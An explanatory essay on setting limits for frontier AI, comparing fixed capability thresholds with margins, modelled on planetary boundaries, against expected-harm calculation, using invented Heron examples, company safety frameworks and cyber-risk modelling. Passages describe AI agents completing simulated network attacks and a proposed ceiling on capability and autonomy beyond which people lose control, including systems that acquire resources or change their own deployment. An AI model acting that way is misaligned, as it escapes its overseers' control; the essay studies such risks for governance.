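# Setting limits on AI capability: fixed boundaries with margins or expected-harm calculation

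## Two ways to say how much AI capability is too much

Limits on AI capability are rules, written in advance, about how capable an AI system may become before its developer must add safeguards, hold the system back or stop work on it. AI companies began to publish such rules for themselves in 2023. There are two ways to set a limit, and they can give opposite answers for the same system. The first is to choose something measurable, such as a test score, and keep the system some distance below the level at which danger probably begins. Earth-system scientists set planetary boundaries on quantities such as carbon dioxide in much the same way. The second is to estimate how much harm the system is likely to do, compare that with the harm somebody has agreed to accept, and base the limit on the comparison.

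### Frontier models and how developers test them

The limits concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out a long series of actions on a computer. There is no agreed size at which a model counts as frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the models can do, without a fixed figure for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and describes a frontier that moves with the technology. A model that led the field in 2024 is far behind today, though it can still do everything it could do then. The term is therefore useful for identifying models that deserve attention, but it is little help in deciding which of them are dangerous.

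Nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do, so developers test it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) mentions benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks; red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model; and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help.

In one test of hacking ability, researchers built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and counted how many steps AI agents finished. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects these results from the test: OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16; and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts.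 GPT-4o was allowed a tenth as much computation as the other two, and scores on this test keep rising with more computation, so a score means little unless the testers also state how much they allowed. Anterola and colleagues consider this test the best public evidence on multi-step attacks, but warn that it does not directly measure how often real crimes would succeed.

Developers have reasons to set capability limits in advance rather than test each new model and then decide what to do. Safeguards against biological weapons or serious cyberattacks may take a long time to prepare, and decisions made without a preset threshold tend to be improvised, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025)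 doubt that AI developers can learn from accidents as they go along, as aviation and nuclear power did, because some possible AI accidents are irreversible or global and new abilities may arrive before the safeguards do. Governments also have a reason to want the limits published, because outsiders can then check a company against its written rule and see when the company weakens it.

### One invented model, two verdicts

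A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, hold back or stop. One example would be the ability to attack a company network from start to finish without help. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. It might allow no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of contributing to a thousand deaths. A red line is a capability or behaviour that, according to some proposal, nobody should ever build or allow, however good the safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of red lines to sources including arms control, where agreements on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines ban the weapons outright.

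A boundary is a limit that people choose, normally on the safe side of the level where they suspect danger begins. The margin is the distance between the boundary and that level. Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome times its harm, added up over all the outcomes, so a 1% chance of losing $500 million is an expected harm of $5 million.

The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, worries about cyberattacks. Under the first method, the company tests Heron on 100 hacking tasks. Its specialists suspect that a model able to solve about 70 of them would let unskilled criminals shut down hospitals, so the company sets the limit at 60, leaving a margin of 10. Heron solves 64, which is over the limit, so the company must add safeguards or withhold Heron. This method requires one measurement and one comparison, and the company doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is.

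Under the second method, the company estimates how much expected harm releasing Heron would add per year, having already announced that it will tolerate $25 million. It plans to sell access only to customers whose identity it has checked. Its analysts think that releasing Heron this way would raise the yearly chance of a $200 million attack by 4 percentage points and the chance of a $10 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. The smaller attack adds $8 million of expected harm (0.04 × $200 million) and the larger adds $10 million (0.001 × $10 billion). The total of $18 million is below the limit, so the company may release Heron.

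The expected-harm calculation can also reject a model that the fixed limit allows. Suppose the company makes a smaller model, Heron Mini, which solves 52 tasks, and offers it as a free download that anybody can copy and strip of its safeguards. The analysts put the added chances at 10 points and 0.3 of a point. The expected harm is then $20 million plus $30 million, or $50 million, which is twice the tolerance even though the model is eight tasks under the limit. Heron as a free download would fail both tests if its added chances were 20 points and 0.6 of a point.

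| Invented release | Tasks solved (limit: 60) | Added expected harm per year (tolerance: $25 million) | Fixed limit | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, checked customers only | 64 | $18 million | Hold back | Release |
| Heron Mini, free download | 52 | $50 million | Release | Hold back |
| Heron, free download | 64 | $100 million | Hold back | Hold back |

Neither method is clearly more reliable in the first two rows. The test score doesn't depend on who gets hold of the model, which is plainly a defect. But the $18 million total depends on a probability of one in a thousand that nobody has observed. If the true probability is two in a thousand, the total is $28 million and the answer changes. The test score may also be wrong, but the company can run the test again.

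Company policies differ in the same way. OpenAI's April 2025 policy defines its "High" cyber threshold by what the model can do, such as automating a complete operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depends on the result, namely whether the model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model can meet OpenAI's condition without meeting Google DeepMind's. They also argue that the limit should include the terms of release, since a model that is unacceptable as a free download may be acceptable if only a few trusted users can access it. The numbers in their cyber calculation are illustrative assumptions, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

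The second method depends on a choice of baseline, which is easy to miss. Heron's $18 million is a marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to the baseline, which here is a year without Heron. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers using quite different baselines, including an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The last two change as new models are released. If a company compares every new model with the one before, five releases in a row that each add $18 million will all pass, even though they add $90 million in total.

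### What companies promised in Seoul

Many current company policies follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

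*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Although "intolerable" describes a level of risk, a company could keep this promise with a list of abilities and no probabilities. The only condition on form is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which in practice favours tests over estimates.

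The term "red line" was already causing confusion. Beth Barnes, founder and head of research of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an agreement to set out "red lines". But a company may go past a Seoul threshold if it adds adequate safeguards, which a red line in the strict sense would not allow.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had also joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). By the end of that year, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Capability thresholds became the usual way to set limits. The Frontier Model Forum calls them an "effective compromise" because they are more closely tied to actual danger than a limit on training compute and easier to measure than risk.

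Under this compromise, a developer can set a capability limit without saying how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria and found no company that stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI quantified severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out factors that affect how probable it is, such as who the attackers are. Heron's developer would then have a limit of 60 but no way to show that 60 is better than 50 or 80.

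### Deriving the limit from the calculation

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed combining the two methods. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to limit, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They also recommend that regulators look into risk thresholds, because regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define them. They would give risk thresholds a more direct part in decisions if estimates of AI risk improve.

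Heron's developer would start from the $25 million. Its analysts would work out which test score corresponds to that much added harm when the company sells only to customers it has checked. If the answer was 67, the company would set its threshold there or somewhat lower, and after that would only need to run the test. A free download would need its own, lower threshold.

A threshold derived from a bad estimate is no better than the estimate, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is still no consensus on what good risk modelling for AI looks like. Translating a level of risk into a level of capability is also difficult. Several participants raised this problem at an AI Action Summit session held by the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Even so, the proposal offers better conditions for making the estimate, because analysts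 can do it before a finished model is waiting for release and outsiders have time to dispute it.

Expert opinion weakly favours this arrangement. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, to take a survey, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statement that risk thresholds should inform release decisions scored 1.22. The statement that they should help set capability thresholds scored 0.56, and the statement that they should be a strict rule, barring the release of any model over the threshold, scored 0.00. Respondents were about equally worried about the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23) and the limitations of existing model tests (1.21). The concern about tests weakens the argument that capability thresholds are preferable because capabilities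 are easy to measure.

Private-sector respondents agreed less than others that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The private-sector group was small, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, and the survey was not a neutral test of the 2024 proposal, since Schuett worked on both. Even so, the companies that would have to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds seem the least convinced that this is needed.

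Others have set a limit without deriving it from an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues do calculate expected harm for cyberattacks, but the lowest threshold they propose does not depend on the result. It applies as soon as a model can complete the whole 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, on a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026, and Anterola and colleagues think going from no successes to occasional ones is enough to justify stronger safeguards, regardless of the estimated harm in dollars.

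When somebody asks to move a fixed limit, the right response depends on whether the limit was calculated or was chosen as a substitute for calculation. If Heron's threshold of 67 came from an estimate, a better estimate is a good reason to raise or lower it. If the company chose 60 because nobody could make a trustworthy estimate, a new calculation that favours release is a much weaker reason to change the limit, and the company would first have to show that such calculations have become trustworthy.

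## How Earth-system science draws a boundary, and what its critics say

The fullest attempt to set limits without first calculating harm comes from environmental science. In 2009 Johan Rockström, a Swedish environmental scientist, and 28 colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on how far people should disturb processes such as the climate, the nitrogen cycle and the ozone layer. They set out the idea in a four-page paper in the journal Nature, *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009), and gave the details in a longer paper, *Planetary Boundaries* (2009).

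Their reference point is the Holocene, the last 10,000 years or so, when the environment was unusually stable and human civilisations developed. They wanted to know how far each process could move before it threatened to push the planet out of that state. They did not estimate how much harm leaving it would cause. They call the conditions inside all the boundaries the "safe operating space".

### How carbon dioxide got a limit of 350

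Scientists set a boundary in five steps. They pick a process that helps keep the planet in its Holocene state, and then a control variable, a measurable quantity on which to set the limit. They look for the level at which the process might reach a tipping point and change abruptly or, if there is no sign of one, the level at which the damage becomes dangerous. Since the evidence never points to one exact level, they state a range, called the zone of uncertainty. Finally, they place the boundary at the safe end of that range.

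For climate change, the main control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which rose from 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation to 387 ppm in 2009. Geological records suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100. The level at which the large polar ice sheets could no longer last therefore lies between 350 and 550 ppm, and the scientists set the boundary at the safe end of that range, 350 ppm. They also capped radiative forcing, the shift in the planet's energy balance, at 1 watt per square metre.

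Rockström and colleagues had two further reasons for caution. Most climate models of the time put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 3°C, but they left out slow changes such as shrinking ice cover and shifting vegetation, which would raise the figure to about 6°C. Parts of the system were also already changing at 387 ppm, including the Arctic summer sea ice and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica.

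The framework's 2015 update narrowed the zone from 350–550 ppm to 350–450 ppm. The boundary stayed at 350 ppm, but the world's position looked much worse. At 387 ppm, the atmosphere had been 37 ppm into a zone 200 ppm wide, less than a fifth of the way through. At 397 ppm, the average for 2013, it was 47 ppm into a zone 100 ppm wide, almost halfway. Most of that change came from the new estimate of the dangerous level, since the concentration had risen by only 10 ppm.

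Scientists can estimate the range from geology and climate modelling, but this evidence doesn't determine whether to stay at the safe end. If the tipping point were equally likely to be anywhere in the 2009 zone, a limit of 400 ppm would have had a 25% chance of being too high, and a limit of 450 ppm a 50% chance. A government willing to accept a 5% chance would have chosen 360 ppm. Someone could therefore accept all the evidence and still prefer 360 or 400 ppm. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that the safe distance depends on how societies choose to deal with risk, and they describe their own approach as conservative and risk-averse.

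This choice also affects whether the limit must change as knowledge improves. Under the 2015 zone, the government that accepts a 5% chance would have to tighten its limit from 360 to 355, and the chance that 400 is too high would rise from 25% to 50%. The limit of 350 would not need to change. (The invented probabilities make 350 look free of risk, but it carries some, because real evidence thins out gradually and does not stop at a round number.) The gap between the boundary and the suspected tipping point also gives people time to react to early warnings. The climate responds slowly, so a limit placed at the tipping point would come too late.

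### Limits where nobody has found a tipping point

Most of the nine processes have no known global tipping point. For these, Rockström and colleagues put the boundary at a level they consider dangerous, with much less justification. For biodiversity, they wanted to measure how far the loss of species weakens the ability of ecosystems to absorb shocks. No such measure existed for the whole planet, so they used the extinction rate, which they called a weaker indicator. Marine fossils suggest a natural rate of 0.1 to 1 extinctions per million species a year. They set the boundary at 10 and described it as a very preliminary estimate, but their evidence does not favour 10 over 5 or 20.

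The nitrogen limit is rougher still. People were converting about 121 million tonnes of nitrogen from the air into reactive forms each year, mostly by making fertiliser and growing crops such as beans. As a "first guess", the scientists proposed limiting this to a quarter, which they put at about 35 million tonnes. A quarter is actually closer to 30 million, so the figure is only approximate. The phosphorus limit has better support, because large inflows of phosphorus helped deplete the oceans of oxygen in the distant past. The proposed limit of 11 million tonnes a year should prevent that for more than 1,000 years, but someone concerned about the next 10,000 might want a lower one.

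The main argument for setting these limits is that the processes affect others that do have tipping points. Forests and soils absorb carbon dioxide, for example, so damaging them can push the climate closer to danger. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Reply in Nature* (2012) gives this answer to a critic who complained that some boundaries were only "fixed limits" and not true thresholds. The centre, where Rockström worked, concedes that science has found no regional or global threshold for land, water, biodiversity or nitrogen, but says that all of them have clear connections to large-scale thresholds. This is a good reason to have some limit, but deciding where to set it would require an estimate of how much each lost forest raises the risk elsewhere.

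In 2015 the framework's authors added a biodiversity index that compares the abundance of plants and animals with its level before industrialisation. They set the boundary at 90% of that level, with a zone of uncertainty extending down to 30%. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations*, a 2020 modelling paper, describes this range as too wide to be of much use for policy. It adds that much of the Earth's land seems to have fallen below the 90% limit already while most ecosystems still function, so either the damage is delayed or the limit is too strict.

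*How useful are "planetary boundaries"?* (2009), a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, complains that readers can easily pick up the precise limits without the uncertainty around them. It calls the extinction figure "a complete shot in the dark".

### Damage below the limit

William Schlesinger, then president of the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies, objected that people can do serious harm without crossing a threshold. In a commentary published alongside the Nature paper, and quoted by Walsh in Time magazine, he wrote that changes in global chemistry should alarm us "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon". The worry is that people will treat a limit as permission to do any amount of damage up to it.

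The ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) later made the same objection more angrily in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*. They warn of an acute moral hazard in which people conclude that they can go on depleting the planet if it isn't obviously collapsing. Rockström and colleagues had given them some grounds for this by ending their 2009 Nature paper with the claim that humanity is free to pursue long-term economic and social development as long as it does not cross the thresholds.

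Rockström and two co-authors replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), before the critique came out in print. They note that the world crossed the ozone boundary in the late 1980s, phased out the chemicals responsible under an international treaty, returned to the safe side and stayed there. They also point out that Montoya and colleagues praise a fixed target, the international goal of protecting 17% of land and 10% of the ocean. Governments could just as easily stop trying once they reached 17%.

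The comparison with the 17% goal is fair, but it only shows that the objection applies to other numerical targets too. The ozone example is weak evidence of how people behave when they are free to approach a limit, because governments phased the chemicals out instead of letting companies emit up to the boundary.

AI developers would be free to approach their limit, and a model well below it can still be dangerous, as Heron Mini was. A sensible rule would therefore also require precautions below the limit, such as safeguards that become stricter as the score rises.

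### Arbitrary numbers and forgotten benefits

The most thorough early critique was *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist, 2012), published by the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank. It reviewed the evidence for each process and concluded that six of them have no global threshold of their own. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues had proposed no numerical limit for two of the six, aerosols and chemical pollution. The table compares the critique's verdicts with the limits they did propose. The boundary is a minimum for ozone and ocean acidity and a maximum for the rest.

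| Process | Control variable | Before industry | Boundary (2009) | Global threshold, according to Nordhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide, ppm | 280 | 350 | Yes |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of aragonite, a mineral in shells | 3.44 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone, Dobson units | 290 | 276 | Partly |
| Phosphorus | Flow into the oceans, million tonnes a year | About 1 | 11 | Speculative |
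| Nitrogen | Taken from the air, million tonnes a year | 0 | 35 | No |
| Biodiversity loss | Extinctions per million species a year | 0.1–1 | 10 | No |
| Freshwater use | Cubic kilometres a year | 415 | 4,000 | No |
| Land use | Share of land turned into cropland | Low | 15% | No |

Where there is no threshold, critics argue, loosening a limit simply increases the damage, and no level stands out as the place to set it. The limits also ignore what people gain from the activity. Meeting the nitrogen boundary would mean cutting the flow by about 70%, from 121 million tonnes to 35 million. Yet farmers in many parts of Africa would benefit greatly from using more fertiliser, and restricting their use would not reduce water pollution on other continents.

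In their follow-up essay *Beyond Planetary Boundaries*, Shellenberger, Nordhaus and Blomqvist (2012) say that any single number reflects the outcomes its authors prefer. They want analysts to present several numbers, with the costs and benefits of each. This is close to the expected-harm method, with benefits added. Blomqvist told Scientific American, in *Walking the Line*, that policymakers should discard the boundaries altogether.

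The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The scientists who proposed the framework accept that most of the processes have no known global threshold, and in 2015 they added regional limits for several of them, which partly answers the criticism about fertiliser. Their critics accept that thresholds are real for the climate and for ocean acidity. They still disagree about whether to set a global limit when there is no threshold to avoid.

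The critics have the stronger argument here, at least where the connection runs through greenhouse gases. If nitrogen matters because it affects the climate, governments can limit greenhouse gases and treat using less fertiliser as one of several ways to comply. That works less well if nitrogen weakens ecosystems in ways that show up in the climate figures only when it is too late. But then somebody has to show how large this effect is, and setting the boundary at a quarter of current use as a first guess doesn't do that. Climate policy uses both methods, with temperature targets alongside estimates of the cost of each tonne of carbon.

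### A fence without a cliff

Montoya and colleagues also argue that the biodiversity boundary has no clear meaning. The extinction rate spikes whenever the last member of a species dies, so its value depends on the averaging period. They date the Polynesians' arrival in Hawaii to about 1,500 years ago and say the settlers wiped out so many species that the global rate would have been exceptional even when averaged over a decade, yet no global collapse followed. They also blame thinking in terms of tipping points for bad policy in European forests, where recommendations meant to avoid a tipping point in timber production favoured thinning and hardier trees at the expense of old-growth woodland.

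Rockström and his co-authors answered that their critics had confused a boundary with a tipping point. They said they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that even where a process has one, they place the boundary short of it. They wrote that if the tipping point is a cliff, the boundary is a fence near the cliff. They were right about their 2009 paper, which makes this distinction, and Montoya and colleagues were wrong to describe ten times the natural extinction rate as a supposed tipping point.

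The ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm reply in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that the image of the fence gives no useful insight and that the revised biodiversity measure has no clear units or method of measurement. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) respond in *A doubly frustrating exchange* that the 2015 update has a table listing the control variable, boundary, zone of uncertainty and current value for every process. So the definitions exist, but nobody can yet measure the preferred biodiversity quantities across the planet, and the framework relies on substitutes. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since objected in *Science Advances* that the biodiversity boundary keeps changing.

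The scientists who proposed the boundary for extinctions say they know of no threshold at which the harm jumps abruptly. A boundary can still be useful if harm grows faster as extinctions increase. Its position then depends on how much harm people will accept, a question the boundary method was supposed to avoid.

### Looking for thresholds in field experiments

Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues later looked for thresholds directly. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (2020), they pooled 36 meta-analyses, each combining the results of many experiments. Together these covered 4,601 field experiments on natural or nearly natural communities, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Ecosystem tipping points unhelpful for developing environmental policies*. The experiments exposed ecosystems to pressures such as extra carbon dioxide or nutrients and recorded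 responses such as how much living matter they produced.

If a threshold exists, responses should be modest up to some level of pressure and much larger beyond it. Hillebrand and colleagues compared the spread of responses at each level of pressure with the spread across all levels combined. In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the size of the response changed with the pressure. But they found no thresholds that a manager could use, and responses varied widely even when the pressure was weak. They concluded that safe operating spaces are unlikely to be quantifiable. Two members of the team, Donohue and Montoya, had also written the 2018 critique.

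The result is less decisive than it sounds, because widely varying responses can hide a real threshold. Other methods do find abrupt changes. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets*, a 2021 synthesis, reports several cases in which ecosystems reorganised under outside pressure, using evidence such as lake and ocean sediments that cover far longer periods than experiments can. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science*, a 2022 paper on entrenched scientific disputes, attributes part of the disagreement to differences in scale, method and the ecosystems studied. This work has little bearing on ice sheets, which nobody can test in a field plot, but it is a reason not to assume that an ecosystem has a threshold merely because one would make a limit easier to defend.

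The same assumption is easy to make about AI. If harm jumps at about 70 tasks, as the specialists advising Heron's developer suspect, a limit of 60 makes sense. If each extra task adds about the same harm, 60 is no more special than 50, and the company would do better to decide how much harm it will accept and set the limit from that.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could easily copy one part of the method now by publishing the suspected danger level, the range of uncertainty and the chosen limit separately. If Heron's developer said that danger probably begins somewhere between 60 and 85 tasks, and that it had set its limit at 60, outsiders could see that it was taking very little risk, which they couldn't tell from the number 60 alone.

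Other parts of this approach transfer badly to AI. One part per million of carbon dioxide means the same in every country and every decade, but a model's score on a hacking test depends on how much computation the testers allow. Climate scientists can also look back over 100 million years to see what the planet was like at other concentrations, but nobody has a record of earlier societies that lived with highly capable AI. The level at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on how well its potential victims can defend themselves, so it can change without any change in the model.

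*Silicon Boundaries*, a project of the University of Oxford's Sustainable Finance Group and the research group Theia Finance Labs, makes this last difference central. It starts from the conditions that a society needs to function, such as trust between people, working institutions and good health. Version 0.1 (2026) lists 45 boundaries in nine categories, from political stability to environmental sustainability. The project is aimed mainly at investors, and its limits apply to the use of AI across a society, not to the ability of a particular model. Stronger regulation or better digital education can raise the amount of AI that a society can absorb, and weak safeguards can lower it. There is also a lower limit, because using too little AI means giving up benefits.

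Planetary boundaries, like the project's thresholds, depend on conditions, although less on conditions that a government can change within a few years. Rockström and colleagues say that losing biodiversity can lower the safe levels for climate change and ocean acidity, and they describe 2°C as a "guardrail" on which climate negotiators were converging. The project therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts its movable thresholds with the fixed ones of climate science, citing 1.5°C and 2°C as examples.

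A larger departure lies in the definition. The project says that a Silicon Boundary is the point at which AI begins to erode one of society's preconditions, and also that it is the point at which the costs start to outweigh the benefits. These need not be the same point. Suppose that a country could use AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends) at four levels of intensity, with benefits and harms in arbitrary units:

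| Level of use | Total benefit | Total harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | −2 |

Total harm overtakes total benefit between levels 3 and 4. But moving from level 2 to level 3 adds 7 units of harm and only 3 of benefit, so level 2 is the best place to stop. If the harm is lost trust, it has begun by level 1. Any of these points could be called "the boundary", and somebody who wanted a margin would stop even earlier. A cost-benefit test inside a boundary is reasonable, but it requires estimates of harm and benefit, which planetary boundaries don't use. The project says it is still defining workable thresholds and indicators. Until it does, anybody who wants to use more AI can claim society has adapted enough to allow it.

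The SAFE AI Operating Point, by contrast, is a proposed ceiling on AI capability and autonomy, beyond which people could no longer keep effective control. The SAFE AI Foundation, an American organisation, proposed it in August 2026. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes the proposal and builds on it. Under the proposal, nobody should build or deploy a system above the ceiling, however few people would have access to it, which makes the ceiling a red line in the strict sense. Five dimensions determine where it lies: capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics.

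Toh and Jain write the rule as *C* ≤ *C*max, where *C* is a system's capability. They give *C*max no value, unit or range of uncertainty, so nobody can use the formula to check whether today's best models are below the ceiling. The formula also leaves out autonomy, which is part of the definition. Toh and Jain do offer a scale for autonomy, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. The scale looks more usable as a control variable, since testers could check for those abilities, but Toh and Jain use it to decide who should have access to a system, not to set the ceiling.

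Below the ceiling, they switch to a calculation. A regulator sets a risk tolerance, and the developer may offer a system as widely as it can while keeping the expected risk within that tolerance. A regulator with a tolerance of $25 million would allow Heron's sales to checked customers and forbid the free download. Using a fixed limit for losing control altogether and a calculation for everything less severe is sensible.

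The ceiling and the calculation can conflict, however. Toh and Jain say that permitted access must fall to zero at the ceiling, and they treat the calculation as an equivalent way of stating the rule. The two are equivalent only if every form of access at the ceiling, however tightly controlled, would exceed the tolerance. Suppose analysts estimated an expected harm of $20 million for a system at the ceiling that only a single vetted laboratory would use. The calculation would allow this use even though the ceiling forbids it. If the ceiling exists because nobody can be trusted to estimate the risk of losing control, the rule should explicitly give the ceiling priority.

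Earth science is also a poor guide to what happens after somebody crosses a limit on AI. Rockström and colleagues judged that people had already crossed three of the nine boundaries they proposed, and the recovery of the ozone layer shows that going back is sometimes possible. A planetary boundary can therefore work as a target to return to. But Toh and Jain point out that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can no longer monitor, update or withdraw the copies. A limit on that kind of release has to hold the first time, which is a reason to set it further from the suspected danger than a limit on a process that can recover.

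## How to calculate the expected harm of a model

The analysts who cleared Heron for sale started from finished probabilities, such as an extra 4 percentage points' chance of a $200 million attack. Real analysts have to build such figures from smaller estimates. They list the ways in which people could use a model to do harm, which researchers call pathways. For each pathway they estimate how many attempts people will make in a year, what share of the attempts will succeed, and how much harm each success will do. Anterola and colleagues write the formula as

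*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *E*[*H*] is the expected harm, *N* the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm per success. The harm that the model adds is this product with the model minus the same product without it, summed over all the pathways.

Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. Then a new model comes out, attempts rise to 12,000 and the success rate rises to 3%. The 360 successes now cost $360 million, so the model has added $160 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $40 million, and the higher success rate alone $100 million. The other $20 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often.

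Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn the formula into a six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose scenarios, break each one into quantities that can be estimated, and estimate the baseline without AI. Then they pick test results that could indicate a change, ask experts how far those results would shift each quantity, and combine the answers. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Anterola and colleagues build on the team's approach.

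### Scenarios and a baseline

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and by what means. For cyberattacks alone, their categories produce 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, keep those that have been common, and add a few that only AI would make practical. Next they split the chance of success into steps small enough for an expert to estimate. Adding steps does not always improve the estimate, because an expert judging whether an attacker will get into a company's network considers many routes without naming them, and a written list of steps leaves some of those routes out.

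Anterola and colleagues use ten cyber pathways, grouped by five levels of attacker skill from beginners to government hackers. Their baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The paper reviews 27 earlier estimates and combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for global spending on cybersecurity. The total covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations, which are harder to price.

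The result depends heavily on the choice of source. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound because many victims never complain. Using $16.6 billion as the baseline would make the results about 30 times smaller.

Lukosiute and colleagues also calculate that AI would have to increase cybercrime by 0.2% to add $1 billion of damage to a baseline of $500 billion, and by 2% to add $10 billion. Nobody could detect a 0.2% rise in a total that is known only to within a factor of ten. So if a company promised that its model would add less than $1 billion a year, nobody could use the worldwide total to check whether it had kept the promise.

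Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among their ten pathways, choosing the number of attempts, success rate and cost for each so that the parts add up to the total. The ten estimates are therefore not independent evidence. They acknowledge this and want to replace the split with figures from insurance claims, breach records and victim surveys.

### From test scores to probabilities

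The hardest part of the calculation is converting a test score into a probability that criminals succeed. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in a test by difficulty, then ask specialists questions like this: if this is the hardest task that a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to succeed at this step of an attack? The specialists answer for about five levels of difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test score to probability. For Heron, they might estimate the success rate of attacks for models that can solve the easiest 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 tasks, and the company would read off the value for 64.

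Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from specialists when there is little data. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the organisers combine the revised answers. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

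Experts can need up to a month of part-time work to produce one set of scenario estimates, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime. In the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts produced estimates for a single scenario. The researchers experimented with using language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

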